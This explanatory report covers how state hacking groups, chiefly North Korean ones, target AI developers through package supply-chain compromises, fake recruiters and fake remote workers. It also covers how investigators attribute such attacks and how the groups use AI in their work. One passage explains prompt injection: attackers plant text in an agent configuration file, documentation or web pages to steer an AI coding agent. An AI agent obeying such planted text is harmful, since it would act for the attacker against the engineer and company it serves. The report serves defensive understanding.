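# How state cyber programs target AI systems and AI developers

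## What AI developers hold that states want, and how attacks are attributed

State cyber programs are hacking operations that governments run themselves or direct through others. They are usually meant for espionage or sabotage, though North Korea also uses them to steal money on a large scale. Microsoft, which publishes a running list of the hacking groups it tracks, classifies anyone who hacks for a state or at its direction as a nation-state actor, whatever the motive. Some of these groups have now reached companies that build AI through their employees, software suppliers and paid accounts. The best-documented cases involve groups working for North Korea and China.

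Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) distinguishes "AI as a Tool" from "AI as a Target", which reports on hacking and AI often merge. AI is a tool when a state's hackers use a model to attack somebody, usually somebody with no connection to AI. Google's analysts watched APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to study known software flaws and check whether attack code worked. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts such use by state-linked groups among the year's notable developments. AI is a target, the subject here, when attackers go after the AI developer or the software that AI systems run on.

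The same operation can use AI as a tool and target AI-related software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that ran much of its hacking through Anthropic's model Claude. The group stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, though the victims made drones, not AI models. Criminals also attack AI software. The only attacker that Google names under "AI as a Target" is TeamPCP, a criminal group, so figures for attacks on AI software in general are weak evidence about what states do.

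### What a thief could take

A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, has a good deal worth stealing:

- Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds the file can run the model without its developer, away from the developer's monitoring, and can retrain it to drop its refusals. (RAND, a US research institute, grades the protection of weights from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against the top operations of the most capable states.)
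- Training data and unpublished research would show a rival which methods worked and which failed, and so save it a lot of expensive experiments.
- With the source code, a thief can copy the company's tools and search its products for weaknesses at leisure.
- A signing certificate is a digital credential that marks software as the company's own. A thief who has it can pass off malware as an official app.
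- An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a paid online service, such as an AI model, on its owner's account. A thief can run the model at the owner's expense and under the owner's name.
- Computing power is useful to anyone who gets into the company's cloud account, whether to run models or to mine cryptocurrency.
- Staff have access to all of the above in varying degrees. A thief who takes over an engineer's laptop, or who gets hired as an engineer, can open whatever that engineer can open.
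- The company's internal AI systems can work for an intruder too. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that an attacker with access to them could use them to find and carry off sensitive information at scale.

Criminals, at least, are already using stolen API keys in attacks. Anthropic traced one key that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole in a series of break-ins. An attacker used it for roughly three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain.

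A developer can also copy some of a model's ability without stealing any files, by training its own model on the other model's answers. This is called distillation, and a developer doing it without permission needs only accounts on the other developer's service. Open-weight models don't need to be stolen because anyone can download their weights.

Google's analysts consider frontier models "highly resilient to direct compromise" and say attackers instead target the components around them: add-ons, configuration files and the libraries that connect models to other programs. Google sells a frontier model and so has an interest in that judgement, but the incidents it lists fit it.

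### How a stranger's code reaches an engineer's laptop

Those outer layers are ordinary software, built in ordinary ways. Suppose an engineer at an AI company is building a web page where colleagues can order lunch, and the page has to fetch menus from restaurants' websites. Many programmers have needed to do this before, so the engineer downloads a package, a reusable piece of software that does it. The package comes from npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers share their work. Axios, which North Korean hackers compromised in March 2026, is a package that does this job.

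Every package has at least one maintainer, often a volunteer, who has the right to publish new versions. The registry offers each new version to everyone, and many projects adopt it automatically. The package may depend on other packages with their own maintainers, so a page with three buttons can easily contain the work of dozens of people the engineer has never heard of.

Once the lunch page works, it goes to the build pipeline, the automated system that assembles, tests, signs and releases the company's software. The pipeline downloads the packages again and needs keys and passwords for many of its steps.

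The engineer may leave much of this to an AI coding agent, which reads and writes code and runs commands on the engineer's machine. If the engineer asks for a vegetarian filter, the agent may choose and install a package before anyone has looked at its name. Some of the agent's instructions come from an agent configuration file in the project, which tells it how to behave and what it may run. The agent also reads documentation, web pages and error messages. An attacker can plant text in the configuration file or any of these other sources to make the agent do what the attacker wants. This is called prompt injection.

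A thief who steals the maintainer's password could publish a version of the menu-fetching package with malicious code added. The menu itself has no intelligence value, but the code would run on the engineer's laptop and in the build pipeline, which also hold keys to much more valuable things. This is a supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust. TeamPCP carried out a series of these attacks in early 2026. One victim was LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many AI providers. Google's analysts report that the group took cloud keys and access tokens directly from build systems, and they expect the LiteLLM compromise to have exposed a considerable number of AI API keys as well.

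### How investigators decide who did it

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published its attribution procedure. Other firms use most of the same types of evidence.

Malware is often the best evidence of who carried out an attack. Attackers reuse their own code, so an analyst may recognise a function name or an odd way of sending data back to the attacker. Unit 42 gives much more weight to a rare tool than to one that anybody can download. The next best evidence is often the server that the malware communicates with, whose hosting company or unusual set-up may match an earlier attack. Server addresses change hands quickly, however, so this evidence goes out of date sooner. The choice of victims can suggest a motive, but Unit 42 also considers whether the attacker chose them to throw suspicion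 on somebody else, which is known as a false flag.

Working hours can also help with attribution. If an operator's commands always fall between nine and six in one time zone and stop on one country's holidays, that is some evidence of a link to that country. Working hours are weak evidence of North Korean involvement, because North Korea shares a time zone with South Korea and Japan and many of its operators live abroad. *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026), a study by the security firms Kudelski Security and Sekoia, found such operators notably in China, Russia and Southeast Asia. Mistakes can help too, such as a typing error that recurs across attacks or a programmer's nickname left in a file.

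None of these clues is enough alone because, as Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* explains, any attacker can reuse servers, buy malware or copy somebody else's bait. Unit 42 therefore attributes attacks in stages. It first groups related events, normally at least two, into an activity cluster, without needing to know who is responsible. If the evidence keeps pointing to a single actor, ordinarily over six months or more, the cluster becomes a temporary group. Unit 42 gives the group a proper name only when its analysts have high confidence overall and several pieces of evidence about each of four things: the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims.

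Identifying the group behind an attack does not by itself establish which government is responsible. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, points out that naming the party ultimately responsible is largely a legal and political question. The evidence can include human sources and intercepted communications as well as forensics. Security companies mostly have forensic evidence, while governments hold most of the other kinds.

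### What "high" and "moderate" confidence mean

Most published attributions include a confidence level. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, adapted from the scale of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines three levels. High confidence means consistent, good-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps and little sign of deception, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means credible and plausible information without enough corroboration, perhaps with some contrary evidence. Low confidence means fragmentary or doubtful information.

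Confidence is separate from likelihood. An analyst may judge something "likely" on weak or strong evidence, and the confidence level is meant to show which. According to research from the US National Intelligence University, the directive that requires American intelligence agencies to state their confidence never defined the levels. Most agencies adopted the same three terms but disagreed about the criteria. Companies may also mean different things by "moderate" confidence.

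CrowdStrike's *STARDUST CHOLLIMA Likely Compromises Axios npm Package* attributes the Axios compromise, with moderate confidence, to the group that Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet. The malware belonged to a family that CrowdStrike has tied to that group alone, and the new version reused old code, including function names. The control server had the same technical fingerprint as a server linked to the group in December 2025. It also matched a server used by Famous Chollima, a different North Korean group known for fake job interviews and fraudulent remote workers. CrowdStrike allowed that Famous Chollima might be responsible, but judged it less likely because the malware was more advanced than that group's usual work.

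The "moderate confidence" rating refers to which of two North Korean teams carried out the attack, not whether North Korea was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft and Google attributed the attack to the same group, which each company tracks under its own name. Their agreement is some evidence for the attribution, but the three firms probably examined much of the same malware, so their conclusions are not independent.

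CrowdStrike's point about advanced malware has held up worse than the rest of the argument. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that, for investigators, sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. It had seen a hacktivist with stolen API keys, various criminals and a state espionage operator each sustain campaigns against many victims that, by its estimate, would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic sees only attackers who use its own models, and it presents these cases as the most notable ones, so they don't show how common such campaigns are. They are enough to show that investigators can no longer conclude that a state carried out an attack just because it was difficult.

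Other evidence can still support attribution. Anthropic attributed the drone-maker thefts to Russia from an operator's language, the methods and the choice of targets, and found this consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group. CrowdStrike's Axios attribution also mostly holds, since it rests chiefly on the reused code.

### Why one group has several names

Security companies often have different names for the same group. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* gives the example of Midnight Blizzard, also known as Cozy Bear, APT29 and UNC2452. Microsoft's names end in a weather term that indicates the country, such as Sleet for North Korea and Typhoon for China. "Storm" with a number is a provisional label for activity that Microsoft has not yet identified. CrowdStrike uses Chollima for North Korea and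 Panda for China. Google long used numbers, with "UNC" for "uncategorized", and in July 2026 began to replace them with names that end in Neptune for North Korea and Castle for China.

The companies cannot easily agree on one list of names, because each defines its groups from different evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) says that exact comparisons between firms' groups "are rarely possible". Microsoft and CrowdStrike have published a mapping between their names, which they describe as a translation guide, not a common standard. The table follows Microsoft's and Google's lists; a dash means that those lists give no equivalent.

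| Microsoft | Google | CrowdStrike | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapphire Sleet | UNC1069, now MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE | Stardust Chollima | North Korea |
| Jasper Sleet | – | Famous Chollima (partial match) | North Korea |
| Coral Sleet | – | – | North Korea |
| Jade Sleet | – | Labyrinth Chollima | North Korea |
| Citrine Sleet | – | Labyrinth Chollima | North Korea |
| Onyx Sleet | APT45, now GRASS NEPTUNE | Silent Chollima | North Korea |
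| Storm-1982 | – | – | China |

Two of these rows need caution. Microsoft's list does not equate Jasper Sleet with Famous Chollima, so that match is based on behaviour. *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet's Insider Access Campaign* (Agarwal and Jamodkar, 2025) describes North Koreans who pose as job applicants and contractors, and CrowdStrike's Famous Chollima label covers such people as well as the fake interviewers. Storm-1982 has no entry under Google or CrowdStrike, but other researchers call it SweetSpecter.

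The "Labyrinth Chollima" entries are out of date. In January 2026 CrowdStrike re-examined its old data and split the group into three (*LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries*, 2026). Golden Chollima and Pressure Chollima pursue cryptocurrency, while the remaining Labyrinth Chollima concentrates on espionage. All three still share tools and servers. "Lazarus", the name newspapers use most, is broader still, and Clifford and colleagues now divide it into six clusters, including Famous Chollima. Attributions to Labyrinth Chollima or Lazarus in articles from 2025 may therefore refer to any of several groups.

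## How North Korea's cyber program is organised and why it turned to software developers

North Korea's need for money explains much of its hackers' choice of targets. Clifford and colleagues date the country's move into theft to about 2014. Until then, its operations were mostly espionage and sabotage, such as that year's destructive attack on Sony Pictures. Bank robbery, ransomware and cryptocurrency theft followed. Sanctions had closed off most lawful ways of earning foreign currency, and hacking is cheap and easy to deny.

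### Who runs the hackers

Two agencies run most of the hacking, and both answer to Kim Jong-un. The General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau (the Reconnaissance General Bureau, or RGB, in older documents) is the military intelligence service and commands the most capable units. The National Intelligence Agency, which was the Ministry of State Security until June 2026, is the secret police. Its hacking group, Reaper, mainly pursues defectors and South Korean activists.

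The ruling Workers' Party sets the direction of the cyber program. Clifford and colleagues observe that hacking units move quickly into new areas after Kim's annual addresses to the party. Schools pick out gifted children between 11 and 17, and some of the colleges they later attend provide about ten years of training by graduation. Many graduates work abroad, partly because North Korea has only 2,325 internet addresses of its own, compared with some 345 million in China.

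The organisation below the two agencies keeps changing, so any chart of the program is provisional. Clifford and colleagues think the regime reshuffles its units on purpose, because agencies that compete for Kim's favour also watch one another. CISA's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign*, a joint advisory by American, British and South Korean agencies, places Andariel (Microsoft's Onyx Sleet) in the RGB's 3rd Bureau. Private analysts still disagree about whether the espionage groups belong to the 3rd Bureau or the 5th.

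The label "Lazarus" covers only six clusters within North Korea's cyber program. They are TEMP.Hermit, Citrine Sleet, CryptoCore, Jade Sleet, Moonstone Sleet and Famous Chollima. Andariel, Reaper and the large espionage group Kimsuky fall outside it. According to Google Cloud, whose analysts track the groups separately, "Lazarus" most often refers to TEMP.Hermit in news reports.

CryptoCore and Jade Sleet work only for money. Both probably grew out of an older theft group, APT38, and CryptoCore appears to be the group that Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet. Moonstone Sleet combines espionage with extortion. It used its own ransomware in 2024 and a criminal ransomware service, Qilin, in 2025.

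The name Famous Chollima refers to the fake IT workers, whose main purpose is to get around sanctions. United Nations resolutions in 2017 removed the lawful basis for employing North Koreans abroad and required those already there to go home by 22 December 2019. Employers can only follow the hiring restrictions if they know a worker's nationality, so thousands of North Koreans take remote jobs under false names and send their pay home.

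In practice these specialities overlap. Nearly all the groups make some money, and the espionage units seem to do it to cover their own costs. Kudelski Security found that fake workers and hacking teams often connect to the internet through the same relay points. Clifford and colleagues also report that hackers have collected intelligence using access they first gained to make money. A company that finds a North Korean thief on its network therefore can't assume that its research is safe.

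### What the thefts bring in

The two largest thefts both hit cryptocurrency exchanges, companies where customers buy, sell and store digital money. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit on or about 21 February 2025. It calls the activity TraderTraitor, a name researchers also use for Jade Sleet. Fortune (2026), citing the FBI's account, reports that the hackers started with the laptop of a software developer at another company, whose platform Bybit relied on. They stole the developer's credentials and eventually emptied Bybit's wallet. Several people had to approve a transfer from such a wallet, but the security company Aviatrix points out that the cryptography does not protect the step where a person reviews and approves a transaction.

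Binance, the world's largest exchange by trading volume, lost about four times as much on or about 29 October 2026. The FBI said North Korea was responsible for stealing more than $6 billion, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The bureau again named TraderTraitor and published a list of cryptocurrency addresses it says the thieves control. Transfers between such addresses are public, so other investigators can follow the money. North Korea denies responsibility.

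Binance's account begins in June, four months before the theft. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance's security team noticed and replaced the device, but the hackers had already learned a good deal about the engineer and the rest of the developer team. They went on to use fake recruitment interviews and Binance's own internal AI tools. Eventually they reached the devices of the engineers who worked on the company's wallets (EconoTimes, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026).

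Binance has an obvious interest in describing the attack as sophisticated, but its account also includes the unflattering admission that it caught the intruders in June and largely considered the matter closed after a laptop was replaced.

According to Bloomberg figures cited in EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026), thieves took $6.36 billion from Binance in 20 minutes. About $2.8 billion of it was later frozen, leaving them about $3.6 billion.

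North Korea's share of all reported cryptocurrency theft depends heavily on a few such days. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) puts that share at roughly 59% for 2025. The security firm CertiK's *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* attributes 79 of the year's 656 incidents (12%) to North Korean groups, along with $2.06 billion of the $3.4 billion lost. Without the Bybit theft, their share of the losses would have been about 30%, still well above their share of the incidents, so they do pick larger targets than most thieves.

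In the first four months of 2026 the share was around 76%, according to the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, and two attacks in April made up much of it. In early November, days after the Binance theft, another analysis firm, Chainalysis, put the figure for the year at 89%, which presumably includes that theft. All these percentages refer to reported losses, and according to the CertiK report, the usual totals leave out hundreds of small thefts from individuals. Taylor Monahan, an independent researcher who tries to count them, puts the total at $6.75 billion over 263 incidents between 2016 and early 2026. By that count, the thieves took nearly as much from Binance in 20 minutes as North Korea had taken in the previous ten years.

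United Nations experts said in 2024 that cyber theft and other illicit finance could pay for about 40% of North Korea's programs for weapons of mass destruction. This is the best-known estimate of where the money goes, but it is rough. It covers more than cryptocurrency, outsiders can only guess at the weapons budget, and it predates the Bybit and Binance cases. The regime also has less to spend than the amount stolen, because the thieves lose some of the money laundering it.

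### From banks to the people who write software

The hackers still take most of their money from financial companies. What has changed is the person they deceive first.

North Korea's hackers began targeting banks in about 2014. Their best-known theft took $101 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Robbing a bank remotely is hard because the thieves have to learn one institution's payment systems, and much of that knowledge is useless at the next bank. The transfer then passes through other banks, any of which can stop it, and somebody has to collect the money at the end.

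North Korea's hackers targeted cryptocurrency exchanges from about 2018. In April of that year Kim told the party that the economy would now come first. Clifford and colleagues say that North Korea had twice as many cyber operators in 2018 as in 2013, and that attacks on cryptocurrency rose as the market boomed. Cryptocurrency suits thieves because nobody can reverse a transfer once the network has confirmed it, and a young exchange may hold as much money as a bank with much weaker defences. By 2022 hackers of all kinds had found an even easier target in "bridges", programs that move tokens from one blockchain to another. Thieves took about $2 billion from bridges in 13 attacks that year, according to The Standard's *North Korean hacker groups stole US$100m in crypto heist last year*, and the FBI blamed Lazarus and APT38 for one of the thefts, of $100 million from a company called Harmony.

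Software controls the money in a cryptocurrency bridge, so anyone who can change that software or use its keys can take the money. This makes the people who hold the keys natural targets.

North Korea's cyber program turned to software developers, most visibly from 2025, because they already have the access that a thief would otherwise have to break in to get. Developers also run other people's code all day, so a request to install a tool or try a programming exercise doesn't seem strange to them, and many are open to a better job. The fake recruiters who exploit this can spend weeks on one person and still make a large profit. Binance says it stopped 57 North Korean attempts in 2026. Even if each had cost $1 million, which is surely far too high, all 57 would have cost less than 2% of the $3.6 billion that remained after the freezes.

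The Bybit hack showed that the targeted developer need not work for the victim. Labour limits how widely the method can be used. Experts told Bloomberg that TraderTraitor may have only about a dozen members, who can court only so many engineers at once, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on a few very rich companies.

From about 2022, North Korean hackers got around the labour problem by compromising software that many companies use. By early 2022 they had tampered with a program from Trading Technologies. An employee of 3CX, which makes a business telephone program, downloaded it that year, and the hackers used it to get into 3CX and tamper with 3CX's program too. The tampering at 3CX was discovered only in March 2023. Aviatrix calls this the first publicly documented case of one supply chain attack leading to another. It puts 3CX's customers at more than 600,000, which is the number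 the hackers could have reached, not the number they robbed. In March 2026 Sapphire Sleet targeted a volunteer instead of a supplier, compromising the maintainer of Axios. It later did much the same to Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents.

Suppose a tampered package reaches 10,000 companies, and one in a thousand keeps something valuable where the malicious code can find it. The hackers get ten useful victims by deceiving only one person, but they can't choose which ten, and they have to find them before anyone reports the package. AI companies install the same packages as everybody else, so hackers looking for cryptocurrency keys can also find an AI lab's passwords without having targeted the lab.

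The program has kept using its older methods as it added new ones. Seven months after the Axios compromise, the Binance thieves targeted an exchange through its engineers.

### How much of the work AI now does

If labour limits how many people a small group can deceive, AI should let it deceive more. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (29 October 2026) examines how far this has happened and ranks the groups on a four-stage scale. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) summarises the scale.

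| Stage | Groups |
|---|---|
| Emerging (experiments) | None |
| Expanding | Emerald Sleet |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet |
| Operationalized (AI throughout the group's work) | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet |

Microsoft's analysts judge the groups' overall adoption of AI to be high, but they find that people still direct the operations and that none is fully autonomous. So far, the groups are doing the same things as before, but faster. Jasper Sleet uses AI to write résumés and interview answers and to keep several invented people consistent. In June, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters from three fake companies.

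The evidence of AI use is stronger for some groups than for others. Microsoft found more than 100 bait PDFs that Onyx Sleet had made in August and September 2026 and tailored to their targets. Metadata showed that dozens were created within minutes, which is hard to explain without automation. The evidence is weaker for Sapphire Sleet. Microsoft thinks the group likely used AI when it compromised software written in the Rust programming language in August, partly because the malware was much better than its earlier work, but the group could also have improved by hiring a good programmer. Emerald Sleet's low position is also uncertain, because the group, better known as Kimsuky, has run AI models on its own computers, where AI companies can't monitor their use.

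In March 2026, Microsoft's Greg Schlomer said on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that he expected the fake IT workers to adopt AI first because their teams choose their own tools. He thought more bureaucratic groups such as Jade Sleet probably lacked that freedom. Seven months later, Microsoft put Jade Sleet in the top stage of its ranking, alongside the IT workers.

Jade Sleet is also the group that the FBI blames for the $6 billion Binance theft, but nobody has confirmed that the theft succeeded because of AI. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts suspect the thieves used AI to research targets and deceive employees, because the recent attacks were so complex and precise. They also think face-to-face meetings may have helped.

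AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, could change how hackers work more than faster writing does. In March Microsoft (2026) had seen only early experiments with agents among the hackers it tracks, and thought that unreliability and the risk to an operation were holding them back. Since late October it has seen Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet using ARTEX, a free AI agent built to test a network's defences by attacking it. The study came out only days later, too soon to tell how much of a break-in the two groups leave to the agent.

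## Fake recruiters and North Korean workers inside technology companies

The North Korean group Famous Chollima was behind 47% of the state-sponsored intrusions at technology companies that CrowdStrike counted between April 2025 and March 2026, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatsDay Bulletin* (2026). The figure covers only "hands-on" intrusions, in which a person operates the victim's system directly, and only those that CrowdStrike could see.

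Some of the group's members pose as employers and infect applicants' computers with malware, while others pose as applicants and get hired. The fake employers mostly want cryptocurrency and the fake employees mostly want a salary, but either may gain access to a company's passwords or source code.

### Job interviews that install malware

Researchers call the fake-recruiter campaigns Contagious Interview. A fake recruiter contacts a software developer on LinkedIn, or the developer answers an advertisement, and the recruiter sends a take-home programming exercise, as real companies do. The exercise contains malware, which runs when the applicant opens or tests the project and then searches for saved passwords and cryptocurrency.

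*Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes one such group, which the security company Expel calls HexagonalRodent and judges, with medium-high confidence, to be part of Famous Chollima. The group accidentally exposed a database that its managers apparently used to track their staff's performance. It listed 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 developers' computers, and 31 campaign codes divided among six teams. If each code belongs to one operator, which Expel could not confirm, the average operator had infected 88 computers.

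The wallets the group recorded in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million. The thieves probably got much less, because many of the wallets need a physical security device that malware can't copy. Expel could trace money from only 13 wallets to a known North Korean address. That address has received about $1.1 million since 2023, some of which may have come from other campaigns.

*Contagious Interview*, a paper by the security research team SentinelLABS, counted more than 230 victims of fake interviews in the first three months of 2025. SentinelLABS thought the real number was probably much higher, so the two counts don't show that the campaigns grew tenfold in a year.

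HexagonalRodent spends little effort on each target and uses AI to prepare much of the bait. The group has built company websites with AI design tools and invented leadership teams, many of them with AI-generated portraits. It also registered one company in Mexico. Expel found two new hacking tools that the group had written with AI, along with some of the prompts. OpenAI described the group's use of ChatGPT as limited and found no novel capabilities in it.

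Hutchins had previously argued that AI wouldn't help unskilled people much with malware, since a model tends to reproduce well-known techniques that security software already detects. HexagonalRodent's attacks partly refuted this. Most personal computers have no security software, so malware aimed at individuals doesn't need to be hard to detect. In the few cases where a target opened the exercise on a work computer, leading security products didn't flag the malware immediately, because it used the same programming languages as the developers' ordinary work. Those cases matter most to an AI company because an engineer's work computer may hold keys to the company's cloud accounts.

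Several applicants asked an AI model to check the code in the exercise. The model easily found the malware, and the applicants publicly exposed the fake recruiters. Members of HexagonalRodent have since asked AI models to check their own exercises, probably to learn how to hide the malware better, so this defence may become less effective. Infecting an employee's computer also doesn't give the hackers access to the employer's network, and Expel saw no attempt by HexagonalRodent to break into one.

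Other teams are making their recruiters more convincing. In Indicator's *I got inside a North Korean hiring scam*, a reporter who went through one of the interviews found that the campaign was now using real people as intermediaries. Some of these people may not know whom they are helping. An intermediary can reassure a nervous applicant better than an AI-generated portrait can, but costs more and may talk to the police.

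### From one laptop into other people's software

Some of the infected developers also maintain packages that other people install. In March 2026 HexagonalRodent infected a user whose full name matched that of a developer of fast-draft, an add-on for a code editor. Nine days later it emerged that somebody had tampered with fast-draft to spread malware that connected to one of HexagonalRodent's servers. Expel had never seen the group attack through the software supply chain before. The group may not have planned this attack and may have found the access among its stolen passwords.

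A larger campaign, PolinRider, does this routinely. Socket, which checks packages for malware, links it to the same cluster of activity as the fake interviews. Socket's *PolinRider* dates the campaign to December 2025 and lists 162 malicious releases of 108 packages, 89 of them from one week around the end of June 2026. The attackers take over maintainers' accounts or tamper with their projects, then rewrite the project's history to hide the change.

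OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider jumps the fence* counts 1,951 tampered projects, belonging to 1,047 owners, on GitHub, where many programmers keep their code. The first count had found 675. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider caused dozens of npm and Go compromises* argues that the attackers mostly didn't choose which packages to poison. They had malware on thousands of developers' computers, and some of those developers happened to publish packages. Individual developers made up 93.5% of the confirmed victims, which fits this explanation better than a campaign against particular companies.

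### Recruiters who pose as AI companies

Some campaigns use fake AI jobs as bait. In November 2025 the security company Validin found a fake job site, which its report *Inside DPRK's Fake Job Platform Targeting U.S. AI Talent* (2025) identifies as a new variant of Contagious Interview. One of the site's fake listings was for a product manager working on Claude, Anthropic's model. Kinion, whose team found the site, told CNN that he knew of no victims. He added that people hiding a job search from their employer are less likely to report anything suspicious, so there may have been some victims.

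Jade Sleet, which the FBI blames for the Bybit theft, used a similar disguise in June 2026. According to IntelFusions' summary of Microsoft's research, between 8 and 12 June the group posed as an AI company that analyses blockchains and approached people working in AI, cybersecurity, blockchain and recruitment. It then did the same using two more front companies. Microsoft infers from the speed and breadth of the campaign that the group used generative AI to study its targets and reach more of them. IntelFusions mentions no victims, so it is unclear how well the campaign worked.

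It is also unclear what Jade Sleet wanted from people who work in AI. The group might have wanted their research, but it normally steals money, and some of these people will own cryptocurrency or have access to a company that does. Recruiters may have been useful because a real recruiter's account is a better disguise than a fake one.

### How a North Korean gets hired

Hutchins thinks that years of layoffs have helped the fake recruiters and hurt the fake workers. Developers who have sent hundreds of applications are less careful when somebody finally replies, and North Koreans looking for remote work have to compete with those developers.

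Placing a fake worker also takes far more preparation. Somebody has to supply an American identity, receive the employer's laptop at an American address, get through the interviews and then do the job.

Nisos (2026), an American investigations company, describes one cell of up to 22 operatives. Between December 2024 and September 2025 the cell sent at least 166,893 job applications, took part in more than 21,645 interviews and received at least 76 offers. That is roughly one interview for every eight applications and one offer for every 285 interviews. Technology companies made up 42.6% of the organisations that offered jobs, and salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $230,000.

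The cell could sustain so many failures because each attempt took little money or effort. According to Nisos' *People, Process, Personas*, brokers sold identity packages and accounts for $20 to $200 each. AI tools wrote résumés to match each job advertisement and suggested answers during interviews. Operatives also acted as one another's references.

The cell paid people in the United States, whom it called "natives", to look after the employers' laptops while operatives controlled them from abroad. A house with many such laptops is called a laptop farm. Natives also attended interviews and helped with drug tests. In one arrangement, the native dealt with colleagues as the employee, the operative did the work, and the two probably split the pay equally. Operatives sometimes passed the work to a third person, whom the employer may never have met.

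Nisos has high confidence that the cell was working for North Korea but only moderate confidence, based on chat messages, that some of the operatives were in North Korea itself, near a mountain called Taraksan. The cell may not be typical, since Microsoft's Greg Schlomer says tools and methods vary between cells.

### What a hired worker can take

In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against four North Koreans over thefts from two employers. Prosecutors allege that Kim Kwang Jin joined a blockchain company in Atlanta around December 2020 and waited until March 2022 to alter its code and steal about $740,000. A colleague, Jong Pong Ju, allegedly took $175,000 from a Serbian company, which had also hired another North Korean on his recommendation.

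The same announcement describes the case closest to AI development, in which the victim was an unnamed defence contractor in California that develops AI-powered equipment. Prosecutors say "an overseas co-conspirator" remotely accessed the company's laptop and files without authorisation between about 19 January and 2 April 2024. Some of the stolen data carried markings under ITAR, the American rules that restrict exports of military technology.

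Prosecutors don't say that the thief took or sought an AI model, and they don't give the thief's nationality. The defendants they name are American, Chinese and Taiwanese. The case is good evidence that the scheme can expose sensitive files at a company that builds AI systems, but weak evidence that North Korea sent someone to get them.

The scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, including the contractor. It earned more than $5 million between about 2021 and October 2024, or roughly $50,000 per company, so many of the jobs probably ended within a year.

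Two of the American helpers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud and money laundering, but not to stealing the contractor's files. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a judge sentenced them to 108 and 92 months in prison.

### Have AI companies hired them?

Google told reporters in May 2025 that it had seen North Koreans among its job applicants, according to *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025), published by the news site Axios, which is unrelated to the software package. In June 2025, a suspected North Korean applied to Nisos for a job as lead AI architect.

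No frontier lab appears to have said publicly that it hired a North Korean worker. That is weak evidence that none has, because companies have little reason to announce such a mistake. Nine security officials told Axios that every Fortune 500 company they had met had hired a North Korean worker by accident. These officials may hear mostly from companies with this problem, but the number is probably still large. KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, did disclose such a hire. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reports that it fired the worker after discovering the deception.

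### What has caught them

Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* describes how the company caught a fraudulent applicant for one of its own jobs before hiring them. The résumé copied phrases from the job advertisement and claimed the applicant had used tools before they existed. The email address was new, and other résumés under the same name gave different backgrounds.

The candidate seemed to be reading answers from the screen during the interview, so the interviewers asked how "Hurricane George" had affected the candidate's home in Florida. There had been no such recent storm, but the candidate reported "minor rain and wind". Nisos played along and sent a specially prepared laptop to the delivery address, which differed from the one on the résumé. The laptop's camera showed a closet full of other devices, and Nisos counted about 20 that belonged to a laptop farm.

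An ordinary hiring manager may not do as well as Nisos, which investigates this kind of fraud professionally. Monitoring after hiring gives a company another chance to catch an operative. Hackread's *North Korean Hacker Lands Remote IT Job, Caught After VPN Slip* describes a company that hired a suspected operative on 15 August 2025, noticed unusual activity through its security systems and dismissed the person within ten days.

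The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes three more cases that the security company Huntress investigated in 2026. An Australian healthcare company had three suspected North Korean workers, who kept connecting through services that hide a user's location. Two of them had suspiciously similar passports. At a financial firm, Huntress found remote-control hardware attached to an employee's computer. In the third case, the suspect was a sales and marketing hire who had started 13 days earlier, using the identity of a real person whose details and mugshot police had posted online after an arrest.

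All of these are successes that someone chose to publish. They show that the checks can work, but nobody knows how many workers have passed them. The Nisos cell's long run of failures doesn't show how often the checks work either, because employers may have rejected its operatives without suspecting them.

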